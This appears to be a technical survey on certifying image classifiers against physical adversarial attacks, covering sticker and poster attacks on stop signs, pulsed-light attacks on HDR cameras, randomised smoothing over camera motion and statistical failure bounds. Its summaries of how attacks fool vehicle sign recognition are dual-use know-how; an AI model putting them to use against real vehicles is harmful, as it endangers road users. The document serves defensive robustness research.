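# Certifying vision systems against physical attacks by sampling and simulation

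## Physical attacks and what a certificate must say about them

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an object, its lighting or the camera that makes a vision model err on the resulting images. The usual example is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which a driver still reads correctly but a neural network may label as a speed limit. A certificate is a stated guarantee about a model's behaviour over a defined set or distribution of conditions, together with its assumptions. Most existing certificates cover small changes to the pixels of a stored image, and there is no standard method for verifying a model against physical changes such as stickers on a sign. Researchers have instead rendered many random scenes and counted the errors, averaged a classifier's answers over random camera movements, computed guaranteed limits on every pixel of a rendered image, or proved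 that the model's answer stays the same whatever appears in one region of the picture.

### From the sign to the network

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras. It divides the path from a scene, such as one with a stop sign, to the car's decision into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

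The path starts at the sign's surface, which an attacker can cover with a printed poster or partly cover with stickers. Dirt, snow and ordinary graffiti also change the surface without an attacker. Light matters as much as paint, because the camera records only the light that the sign reflects or emits. Attackers have changed this light by projecting images onto objects and pointing lasers at traffic lights, and sunbeams, shadows and weather change it too.

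The camera pose consists of six numbers that give the camera's position and orientation, and it changes continuously as the car approaches. An attack may work over only part of the approach. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which a car drove towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 m away, and the sign fooled the object detector at 25 m and 20 m.

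The lens then turns each point of light into a small blur pattern, the point-spread function. Focus and raindrops change this pattern, and an attacker with access to the camera can change it too. For example, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) uses a small scratch on the lens to produce a streak across the image.

An attacker can also exploit the time a camera takes to expose and read out an image. Many sensors read their rows one after another, so a fast-flickering lamp leaves stripes. Many cameras also merge several exposures of different lengths into one picture with detail in both bright and dark areas, which is called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed light at such cameras. The pulses fell unevenly across the exposures, and the merged image often came out darker, although the attacker had added light.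 Relative to a steady light, an iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark frames 50.0% of the time and a Wyze security camera 33.7%. The damage happens before any network receives the frame. Domeke and colleagues also separate the settings an attacker picks (the lamp's height, distance, aim, strength and pulse rate) from the operating conditions (camera height, ambient light and frame rate). A certificate needs the same division, because covering conditions that vary by chance is different from covering a lamp that an attacker has tuned.

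The sensor adds shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons and increases with the light, and read noise, which comes from the electronics and does not depend on the light. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) describes them with two parameters, k and σ, which give a signal s a noise variance of roughly ks + σ². Simple pixel-noise models assume that this variance is constant. An attacker influences the noise mainly by changing how much light reaches the sensor.

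Camera processing comes after that. Each sensor element typically records one colour, so software fills in the missing two. It then corrects colour and tone, removes noise, rescales and often compresses the image, and it may send new exposure settings back to the sensor. Manufacturers do this differently and keep many of the details secret. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) used those differences to attack individual camera types. The network then receives the processed image as an array of numbers and returns a label, so a proof about the network alone covers only this last step.

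### Attacks that survive the camera

Early work on adversarial images fed them to a model as files. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether such images still fool a model after being printed and photographed. They changed each pixel by at most 16 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, printed the images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, and ran a standard classifier on the cropped photographs. Their crudest method takes a single step in the direction that raises the model's error. With this method, the classifier was right on 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, against 79.8% of the clean ones. A finer method worked far better on files but worse on paper. The classifier got 1.0% of its images right before printing and 60.0% after. To find the cause, they applied simple transformations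 in software. Changes of brightness and contrast undid few attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80–90% of the finer ones. Whether a subtle attack works at all therefore depends on the lens, the sensor and the processing.

Two papers of 2017 built this variation into the attack. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, optimised an object's surface pattern over many random views at once. Write x for the original pattern, x′ for the altered one, t for a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, and y* for the wrong label the attacker wants. The method looks for the x′ that maximises

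E over t∼T of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where d measures the visible difference between the two patterns and λ sets how much that difference counts. Each step of the search draws fresh transformations and averages over them. For solid objects t is a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of a scene and a camera, and T includes distance, rotation and lighting, with extra terms for camera noise and the colour errors of the 3D printer. The authors printed a turtle and took 100 photographs of it from many angles. The classifier called it a rifle in 82, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2.

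An object's "adversariality" is the share of random views that yield a particular wrong label, y*. Except that it counts only one wrong label, this is a failure probability, the chance that the model errs when conditions are drawn from a stated distribution. Attackers were using sampling to estimate the same sort of quantity that statistical certificates try to bound.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to a real stop sign. They optimised over photographs of real signs as well as synthetic transformations, because they expected synthetic ones to miss physical effects. Black and white stickers made the classifier label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 100% of images taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of frames sampled from a moving car. These figures come from classifiers they had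 trained themselves and pictures they had cropped to the sign by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly, the rate of the intended wrong label fell to 70% on average.

Attacks on production cars have had more mixed results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published methods for hiding signs on four recent car models, in 30 combinations of method, sign, car and the substitute network used to design the attack. They ran each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they moved an attack to an unfamiliar model. One likely reason for the difference is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, so a single correct detection defeats a hiding attack.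 The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, because one false detection is enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested such attacks using printed patterns that people take for logos or graffiti. The patterns succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, and in 97% of tests on the sign recognition of two commercial car brands.

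A certificate must therefore define the error it rules out. A wrong label in one frame is different from a sign missed during the car's whole approach. Wang and colleagues describe a case where an attack that succeeds in half the frames hides the sign from the car 0% of the time and makes it detect a false one 100% of the time.

Defences help, but physical tests can overestimate how robust they make a classifier. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a trial with two paper bars on a real speed-limit sign. Four standard classifiers were right in 6 of 16 photographs, and in 12 of 16 after training with the paper's method. The bars were designed against fixed models, not the defended ones, and the paper leaves attacks that use direct access to the network for future work. Twelve of 16 is a form of empirical robust accuracy,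 the share of test images on which no tried perturbation caused an error. It can only overestimate the true figure, since a better, untried attack may exist.

### The ball of small pixel changes

Certificates are meant to close that gap by covering every attack in a defined perturbation set. In the usual case the set is a ball around an image x₀, which Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write as

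B(x₀) = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The subscript p specifies the distance measure. Under the most common choice, the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. The certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every image in B(x₀). Researchers then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of the stated size.

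A small ball excludes the sticker attack, because a white sticker on a red sign changes the pixels it covers by a large part of their range. But the ball is also too broad, because it allows every pixel in the frame to change, whereas the attacker in *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) can alter only a printed patch on the object.

Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem, as a change of viewpoint shows. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns through 10 degrees. The pixel goes from black to white and then to grey as the edge of a letter passes across it. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm ball that contains all these views needs an ε close to 1, and at exactly 1 it contains every possible image. Even ε = 0.5 is too large. A uniformly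 mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image, so it falls inside both the ball around a stop sign and the ball around a yield sign. No classifier can be certified on both balls, because it would have to give the grey image two labels.

Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, while a camera pose consists of six. The possible views of a fixed scene from a moving camera form a six-dimensional surface in the space of images. The ball around them extends in all 3,072 directions and includes static, half-erased letters and signs whose pixels have each changed independently. A verifier has to prove the label for all of these images before it has proved anything about the real views. Durand and colleagues say the resulting bounds are too loose to establish robustness. A failed proof is just as uninformative, because the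 image that breaks the classifier may be one that no camera could produce.

The remedy is to define the perturbation set in physical terms. Let θ stand for the conditions, such as pose and lighting, let R(θ) be the image they produce, and let Θ be the range of conditions of interest, for example every camera shift of up to 10 cm. The perturbation set is then exactly { R(θ) : θ in Θ }. However, the certificate now depends on the assumptions built into R. Durand and colleagues, for instance, assume a flat sign with nothing in front of it, an ideal pinhole camera and a lens whose distortion is known.

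### Three forms of guarantee

Write f for the classifier and y for the correct label. The most demanding guarantee covers every condition in a set:

f(R(θ)) = y for all θ in Θ

Durand and colleagues aim for this form. The standard tool is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each step's output from limits on its input. Such a method is sound if it never certifies something false when its assumptions hold. The result doesn't depend on chance, so only a wrong assumption or a programming error can make the certificate false.

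A guarantee can also cover every condition and yet rest on a statistical estimate. Randomised smoothing works this way. It replaces a classifier f by a new one, g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise disturbs the input. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, f returns the leading label with probability at least a, and no other label has a probability above b. Then g keeps its label for every change to the input of Euclidean length less than

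R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where R is now a radius and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The result covers the worst change within the radius, including one that an attacker has searched for. Nobody can compute a and b exactly for a large network, however, so the user estimates them from a finite sample of noisy inputs. An unlucky sample can yield a false certificate, and the confidence level states how often the procedure avoids this. In the form given here the radius counts pixel changes, so it inherits the troubles of the ball.

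The weakest guarantee allows some failures. It fixes a distribution D over conditions and limits the share of them on which the model errs:

P over θ∼D of [ f(R(θ)) ≠ y ] ≤ p

This also comes with a confidence level when it is based on a sample. It requires little of the model or the renderer, because an assessor only needs to draw conditions, produce images and count errors. It does not identify the conditions that cause errors, and an attacker has no reason to draw conditions from D.

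### Failure probability and confidence

Suppose an assessor draws n independent conditions from D and the model fails on k of them. The observed rate k/n is an estimate and guarantees nothing. The Clopper–Pearson method turns the count into an upper bound. It finds the failure probability p at which k or fewer failures in n trials would have a chance of only α:

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

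Any larger p would make a result this good even less likely, so the assessor rejects every larger p at confidence level 1 − α. With no failures, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = α. For 1,000 trials and 99% confidence, (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01, which gives p ≈ 0.46%. A model that failed on 0.46% of conditions would have a 1% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. A single failure in the 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.66%.

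The 0.46% is an upper bound on how often the model errs under D. The 99% is the procedure's confidence level, which means that an assessor who repeated the whole procedure many times would obtain a true bound at least 99% of the time. It does not mean that the model is right on 99% of conditions. The same 1,000 clean trials also support a bound of 0.30% at 95% confidence, or 0.69% at 99.9%.

To show with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is below a small bound p, an assessor needs about ln(1/α)/p trials without an error. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles this number, while a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Showing a failure probability below one in a million at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million trials without an error.

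Very small samples prove little. Wang and colleagues could not calculate statistical significance for their single combinations, because every result was either three out of three or none out of three. The binomial bound still applies, and at 99% confidence, no successful attacks in three runs is compatible with an attack that works up to 78% of the time.

All of this assumes independent trials from the stated distribution, and video frames can easily violate that assumption. Eykholt and colleagues took their drive-by frames from pairs of consecutive recordings. Neighbouring frames in such recordings share the sign, the camera and nearly the same light. A thousand frames from one drive towards a sign carry much less information about other days and roads than a thousand separately drawn conditions would, so putting n = 1,000 into the formula would give a bound far tighter than the evidence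 supports.

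## Smoothing a classifier over camera movements and other physical parameters

Like error counting, randomised smoothing relies on random trials, but it uses them to obtain a worst-case guarantee. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over many disturbed copies of each input, and not to the original network.

The proof behind smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it holds for any architecture and size. Smoothing therefore worked on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, when methods that track bounds through every layer were still too slow or too loose. If the random disturbances are camera movements, the certificate covers every movement within a radius measured in centimetres or degrees, which an engineer can compare with how far a camera can shift in its mount.

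### Where the radius comes from

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image x, and the network f gives the leading label to at least a fraction a of the noisy copies. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the noisy copies are centered on x + δ instead of x, and the leading label's share may fall. The proof bounds this drop.

The answer depends on which noisy images receive the leading label, and for a large network nobody knows the shape of that region. The proof therefore assumes the worst shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart, identifies it. The worst region collects the images that lose the most probability when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. For two Gaussians of equal spread, these images fill a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. The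 half-space must hold a share a of the original noise, so its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(a) standard deviations from x in the direction of δ. The attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so the leading label keeps a share of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(a) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With a = 0.9 and a change of one standard deviation, at least 61% of the noisy copies still get the leading label. By the same argument, a rival label that starts with a share of at most b can rise to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leading label stays ahead as long as the first quantity exceeds the second, which means

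‖δ‖ < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

This is the radius given earlier. In practice, users often estimate only a and set b to 1 − a, since the probabilities of the other classes sum to at most 1 − a. The radius is then σ · Φ⁻¹(a), and the classifier abstains unless a is above one half.

Nothing in this argument refers to pixels as such. It needs only a Gaussian whose centre moves when the attacker acts.

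### From pixels to physical parameters

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, used this freedom to carry the theorem, which they take from 2019 work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, over to parameters such as an angle. Write ψ(x, u) for the image x after a transformation with parameter u, for example a shift by u pixels. The smoothed classifier g draws random parameters v from a Gaussian, applies each one to the image it receives, and returns the most common label. If an attacker has already applied u, the classifier sees ψ(ψ(x, u), v). Suppose the transformation composes by addition:

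ψ(ψ(x, u), v) = ψ(x, u + v)

The classifier then in effect draws parameters from a Gaussian centred on u instead of zero. The derivation above covers this case, so the same formula applies, with σ and the radius now in the units of the parameter. The size of the change in pixel values no longer matters, even though a shift of a few pixels can make it very large.

Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, sorted common transformations by how they compose. Shifting an image by whole pixels composes by addition if the gap left at the edge is filled by reflection, but not if it is filled with black, because shifting the image back cannot restore what was lost. Gaussian blur also composes by addition when its parameter is the squared width of the blur.

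Brightness and contrast are a less tidy case. Li and colleagues model them as x → eᵏ(x + c), where c shifts the brightness and k sets the contrast. Applying (k₁, c₁) and then (k₂, c₂) gives

eᵏ¹⁺ᵏ² · (x + c₁ + e⁻ᵏ¹c₂)

The result is again one brightness and contrast change, but the first contrast change has rescaled the second brightness shift, so the parameters do not simply add. Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if any two applications of it are equivalent to one with some new parameter. They proved a more general theorem that covers this class and allows noise distributions other than the Gaussian. On 500 ImageNet photographs, their smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 61.4% for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40% each. An attack within the same limits reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.0%. However, the formula puts no upper limit on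 pixel values, whereas a real sensor saturates, and darkening the image afterward cannot recover detail from an area that has gone fully white.

### How interpolation and rounding break the proof

Rotations do not compose exactly on a pixel grid. Turning a picture by 15 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30 degrees once. After a rotation, most of the new pixel positions fall between old ones, so software averages the four nearest pixels. Rotating twice means averaging twice, which leaves a slightly softer picture than a single rotation. Rounding each pixel to one of 256 levels adds a further small difference. The proof requires the two images to be identical, so even differences too small to notice invalidate it.

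This also affects certificates issued while the system is running. With additive noise, the original image lies within some distance of the received one, so a classifier that is stable within that distance must give both the same label. But rotating a photograph back does not recover the original, so stability around the rotated photograph does not guarantee that the original would get the same label. Fischer and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of guarantee. An individual guarantee holds for the received image, which may have been attacked. A distributional guarantee comes from certifying clean test images in advance, and it supports only an expectation about new images from the same source.

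Their repair uses two layers of smoothing. They first compute an upper bound, E, on the interpolation error, which is the Euclidean distance between the twice-rotated image and the image rotated once by the total angle. The inner layer adds ordinary pixel noise to make the network stable against any pixel change of length up to E, so it classifies both images the same way. The outer layer smooths this stabilised classifier over random angles. The method is slow because each random angle needs its own batch of noisy copies. For each ImageNet-sized picture, they used 50 angles and 2,500 noisy copies per angle, or 125,000 runs of the network, which took about 100 seconds.

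On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this certified 50% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. However, the certificate formally holds only against an attacker who picks angles at random. Computing the worst interpolation error over all angles was too slow for large images, so the team used the largest error among ten random angles. A certificate depends on both the theorem and the software that computes it, and the team corrected some of its published results after finding a bug in its code.

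Li and colleagues close the gap left by the random angles. They divide the range of rotations evenly, rotate the image to each angle, and use pixel noise to compute a certified radius around each rotated copy. They then prove that the image at any angle in between lies within the certified radius of one of the copies. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the image can change as the angle changes. A second, finer grid of angles tightens this limit without more runs of the network. For small images, they use 556 angles on the first grid and 200 between each neighbouring pair.

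This certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs for every rotation within 30 degrees, compared with 16% for the earlier method, which assumed a weaker, random attacker. Smoothing made robustness to rotation provable but did not increase it much. Under the strongest attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the smoothed classifier was right on 37.8% of images and an undefended classifier on 37.0%. The undefended classifier was also right on 74.4% of unrotated images.

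Many physical effects have no convenient formula. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying et al., 2022) trains a second network to imitate such an effect, then smooths the classifier over the imitation. This network encodes the image and the parameter separately, adds the two codes and decodes the sum into a new image. Because the parameter enters through addition, extra noise in the coded layer can account for the difference between applying the effect twice and applying it once with another parameter. This gives a certificate of radius R for the imitated effect. If the imitation differs from the real effect by less than ε, the certified radius for the real effect is at least R(1 − Aε), where A depends on the imitation network and not on the classifier.

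The method certified 45.3% of small CIFAR-10 images against a pixelation effect that none of the earlier methods could certify against, and it also handles several kinds of blur. TSS did better on rotations within 10 degrees, certifying 70.6% against 65.6%, because it uses a bound made specifically for rotation. For a physical attack, the weak point is ε, the limit on the imitation's error. The theorem requires that limit to hold for the image and parameters in question, and a low average error on test pictures does not guarantee this.

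### Moving the camera instead of the picture

All of these methods transform a flat picture. When a camera moves, however, near objects shift more than far ones, and hidden surfaces come into view. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) handles these effects by redrawing the scene from a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points with known positions in space.

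Their renderer is simple. Let P be the position of a point, t the camera's shift, Q its rotation, and K a matrix that holds the focal length and the image centre. The point lands at the image position ρ given by

[ρ, 1] = (1/D) · K · Q⁻¹ · (P − t)

where D is the point's depth, its distance from the camera measured along the viewing direction. Several points may land in the same pixel, and the pixel then takes the colour of the nearest one. The renderer repeats this for every pixel.

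This solves the interpolation problem that arises when flat images are rotated. If the camera moves twice, the renderer computes the total movement and draws the final view directly from the points, rather than transforming the first picture. Two movements therefore give exactly the same image as the equivalent single movement, so the smoothing proof still applies.

The theorem covers a shift (t₁, t₂, t₃) together with a rotation by an angle φ about a fixed axis. If the random movements have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ for the shifts and σᵩ for the angle, the smoothed classifier keeps its label whenever

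√( (φ/σᵩ)² + (t₁/σ₁)² + (t₂/σ₂)² + (t₃/σ₃)² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

The axis has to stay fixed because angles add only for turns about the same axis. A camera that tilts up and then rolls ends in a different orientation from one that rolls and then tilts up. Two such turns still combine into a single rotation, but adding their parameters does not give its angle and axis, so the formula does not apply to a loose mount that can pitch, yaw and roll together.

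Under the composition rule in the paper's proof, a movement (Q₁, t₁) followed by (Q₂, t₂) produces a total shift of t₁ + Q₁t₂, because the second shift is relative to the direction the camera faces after the first turn. After a turn of 7 degrees, a sideways shift of 10 cm ends about 1.2 cm from where simple addition would put it. If the random shifts have the same spread in every direction, the formula for combined turns and shifts still holds, because turning their Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged. The theorem also allows unequal spreads, for which the formula needs a correction. The issue doesn't arise in the paper's experiments, which move the camera along or about one axis at a time.

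### A worked radius

For movement along one axis, the formula reduces to (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)). Suppose the random movements have σ = 0.1 m, the leading label has a share of at least a = 0.9, and no rival has more than b = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, the radius is 0.05 × 2.56 ≈ 0.128 m. The label stays the same while the camera is within 12.8 cm of its original position on that axis.

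The number of samples limits this radius even for a perfect network. If 1,000 random views all receive the same label, the Clopper–Pearson bound at 99% confidence gives that label a share of at least 0.9954, which corresponds to the 0.46% failure bound calculated earlier. Φ⁻¹(0.9954) is about 2.6, so the radius can't exceed roughly 0.26 m. Ten thousand views with the same label would raise the limit only to about 0.33 m. Increasing σ extends the radius with less computation than adding samples, but it also makes the network classify views from farther away, where it is more likely to be wrong.

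### The MetaRoom experiments

To test the method, Hu and colleagues built MetaRoom, a simulated room with a small table on which they placed 20 everyday objects one at a time, including an apple, a laptop and a rubber duck. The point cloud has a spacing of 2.5 mm. The test set consists of 120 views from 2.8 m away, and each training view differs from them by at least 15 degrees, so the network can't memorise the answers. For every test view, the team drew 1,000 random camera movements and computed a certificate at 99% confidence.

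The best-known result is for movement towards or away from the object, where certified accuracy was 81.7% (98 of the 120 views) for every position within 10 cm. The table gives the results for all six axes, using a standard ResNet-50 network trained on randomly moved views. The first two columns of percentages are empirical robust accuracies, measured by trying 100 camera positions within the range.

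| Camera movement | Range | Network alone, 100 positions tried | Smoothed, 100 positions tried | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away from the object | ±10 cm | 77.5% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 84.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 86.7% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 85.0% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 93.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

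The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy should lie between the last two columns, because testing positions can only overestimate it and the certificate can only underestimate it, apart from statistical error. On the depth axis the two columns differ by only one view out of 120, an unusually small gap for a robustness measurement. Smoothing itself also improved robustness on every axis. It helped most with sideways movement, where the network alone classified only 63.3% of views correctly throughout the range.

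The black-box proof holds for any network, but it gives a useful radius only if the network already classifies most of the random views correctly. Without training on moved views, certified accuracy for the same architecture fell to 55.8% on the depth axis and 50.8% for sideways movement.

The confidence level applies to each view separately. At 99%, the procedure may issue up to one false certificate per hundred attempts on average, so some of the 98 certificates may be false. Achieving 99% confidence in the whole set would require running each test at a much stricter level, which shortens every radius.

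All six ranges equal one standard deviation of the random movements. With b set to 1 − a, a view passes if the lower bound on its leading share exceeds Φ(1), about 84%, which takes roughly 870 matching labels out of 1,000. If the camera may shift by one standard deviation in all three directions at once, the left side of the theorem becomes √3, and the leading share has to exceed about 96%. MetaRoom contains no such test, though a camera knocked out of place will seldom move along only one axis.

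The room is also easy in some respects. The walls, floor and table are matte, which prevents reflections, and the images are only 160 × 90 pixels. A robot-arm trial in the same paper used real photographs but produced no certificates.

### The need for many views and a dense map

The main objection to camera motion smoothing is that the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many views of the same scene. A car's camera provides one view at a time, so the system would have to physically shake the camera or render the other views from a map. At 30 frames a second and 1,000 views per frame, it would need to produce and classify 30,000 images every second. If the manufacturer deploys the original network to save time, the certificate does not apply to it.

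The method also needs a dense point cloud of the whole environment, which Hu and colleagues list among its limitations. Someone can scan a fixed robot cell or a warehouse aisle once, but a map of a public road would have to include parked vans, wet leaves and anything else present when the camera took its picture.

The point cloud would also have to include the attack. A sticker on a stop sign changes the colours of some points in the cloud, and the theorem covers movements of the camera around a given cloud, not changes to the cloud. If the sticker already makes the smoothed classifier mistake the sign for a speed limit, a valid certificate may guarantee that the same error persists for every camera position within 10 cm. Certified accuracy excludes such cases in a test set, where the right label is known, but the right label isn't available on the road. Smoothing over camera movements therefore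 protects against a displaced camera or an adversary who controls the viewpoint, but altered surfaces require other methods.

### Replacing random views with random pixels

Two years later, much of the same team tried to remove both requirements in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which returns to ordinary pixel noise. The deployed classifier needs only the one image it receives, and it adds noise to that image many times. Rendered views are needed only to compute the certificate, which can be done in advance.

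The proof relies on how the simple renderer colours pixels. As the camera slides along one axis, each pixel keeps the colour of one point until it jumps to the colour of another. The method divides the camera's range into steps so small that no pixel jumps more than once within a step. At any position within a step, each pixel therefore has the same colour as in one of the views at the step's two ends.

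This limits how far an in-between image can be from the nearer of the two views. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the views. Each pixel of the in-between image matches at least one of them, so it adds to the distance from the other view only. The squared distances to the two views therefore sum to at most d², and the smaller distance is no more than d/√2. If the certified pixel radius around every view is larger than this, the classifier gives the same label along the whole range. The condition is

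max over i of d(i, i+1)/√2 < (σ/2) · min over i of (Φ⁻¹(aᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(bᵢ))

where i numbers the views, d(i, i+1) is the distance between neighbours, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the label shares at view i.

The paper's abstract reports about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the image frames. The 80% is relative to the accuracy of camera motion smoothing, the older method, and is not a share of test images. For movements of up to 1 cm along the depth axis, the new method certified 39.2% of views and the older one 49.1%, a ratio of about 80%. The new method needed 3,500 rendered frames and the older one 10,000, a ratio of 35%. At 2 cm, the new method certified 30.0% and the older one 47.5%, which lowers the accuracy ratio to 63%. These results also depend on a separate network that removes noise before classification, without which the new method certified 22.3% at 1 cm.

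The baseline of 49.1% at 1 cm is lower than the earlier paper's 81.7% at 10 cm, despite the smaller camera movement. This is probably because the comparison used the same networks for both methods, and these had trained on pixel noise instead of random camera movements. Each method does best with its own kind of training. At 10 cm, pixel-wise smoothing without the noise-removing network certified 14.2% of views, so giving up random camera views reduces the share of certified views far more than the headline ratio suggests.

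Frame counts also leave out the number of network runs. If the network classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 3,500 views, it runs 35 million times to certify one scene, while camera motion smoothing needs 10,000 runs. Using fewer frames but more network runs makes sense if rendering or capturing a view is much slower than running the network, as Hu and colleagues assume.

A variant of the method replaces the full map with the points visible in a single frame, which a depth camera or a stereo pair can measure. It assumes that any unseen point stays hidden behind a visible one throughout the movement. A pedestrian stepping into view from behind a van would violate this assumption, and so would the van's far side if the camera moved enough to reveal it. The variant needed 5,900 frames and certified 40.0% of views at 1 cm, about the same as with the full map.

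### Noise shaped by the data

Pixel noise is a poor substitute for physical variation because it spreads over every direction in the space of images, most of which don't correspond to any camera movement. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) learns better directions from examples. For each image, it finds the 500 nearest neighbours in a data set and computes the directions in which these neighbours differ most. It then adds large noise along those directions and none along the rest.

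The mathematics barely changes, because dividing each direction by its own spread turns the stretched noise back into a round Gaussian, for which the certified region is a ball of radius σ · Φ⁻¹(a). Undoing the division stretches the ball into an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions where real images vary more. On photographs of faces, with σ = 1, a smile detector smoothed in this way had a certified accuracy of 86%, against 45% for one smoothed with ordinary noise, which answered "no smile" for every image.

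Part of the difference comes from how the methods were compared. Both used the same σ, but one multiplies it by the spread of the neighbours and the other applies it to every pixel, so the disturbances differ in size, as Niazi and colleagues note. Tests with disturbances of matched size suggested that much of the benefit comes from limiting the noise to a few directions.

The guarantee has two limitations against physical attacks. The certified ellipsoid extends only in the directions spanned by up to 500 neighbours, so it excludes a sticker unlike anything in the data set, and even a photograph with a little ordinary sensor noise. The theorem also assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for the clean image. It doesn't cover a deployed system, which receives only the attacked image and would therefore look up different neighbours and use different noise.

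The idea could still suit camera movements. A renderer can supply any number of nearby views of a scene, so the variation between images would have a known physical cause and wouldn't need to be guessed. Niazi and colleagues test faces, segmentation and image retrieval, but not camera positions or lighting.

### Paying for fewer samples

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most full certificates with a quick check, which requires fewer network runs but gives a weaker guarantee. The system adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the label if its score is above a threshold.

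The method sets the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images similar to those the system will process. It runs the full certificate once on each image before deployment. The quick check can give a false approval only on images that the full certificate fails to certify, so the method chooses the lowest threshold at which the quick check rarely approves one of them. A correction based on the smoothing formula then extends the result from clean images to attacked ones.

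On ImageNet, with a small radius in pixel space, the number of network runs per image fell from 2,000 to 51, with one for the check and 50 to determine the label. The share of images that were both correct and certified fell from 56.1% to 48.5%. In a second mode, the system runs the full certification whenever an image fails the quick check. This mode approved as many images as before but averaged 829 runs per image.

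The quick version saves so much because it limits only the average rate of false approvals over many images, whereas the full certificate covers each image separately. Here the limit was 5%, and the measured rate was 2.3%. The rate may be higher for a rare class of sign or an unusual kind of scene, and the limit may no longer hold if the incoming images change. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the quick version for tasks such as auditing large data sets, where some false approvals are tolerable.

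The image experiments cover only pixel changes. In principle the framework accepts any smoothing scheme, and camera motion smoothing would benefit more, since each avoided run also saves rendering a view. But an attacker who can choose the junction will look for scenes that the check wrongly approves, and an average failure rate over all junctions does not limit the rate at the chosen one.

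## Estimating how often a model fails across rendered conditions

Smoothing gives a guarantee for every condition within a radius, but only for a modified classifier and only for conditions that combine in a suitable way. An assessor who accepts a guarantee about the average failure rate instead can test the original system on anything a renderer can draw. The assessor renders many random scenes, counts the errors and calculates an upper bound on the failure probability.

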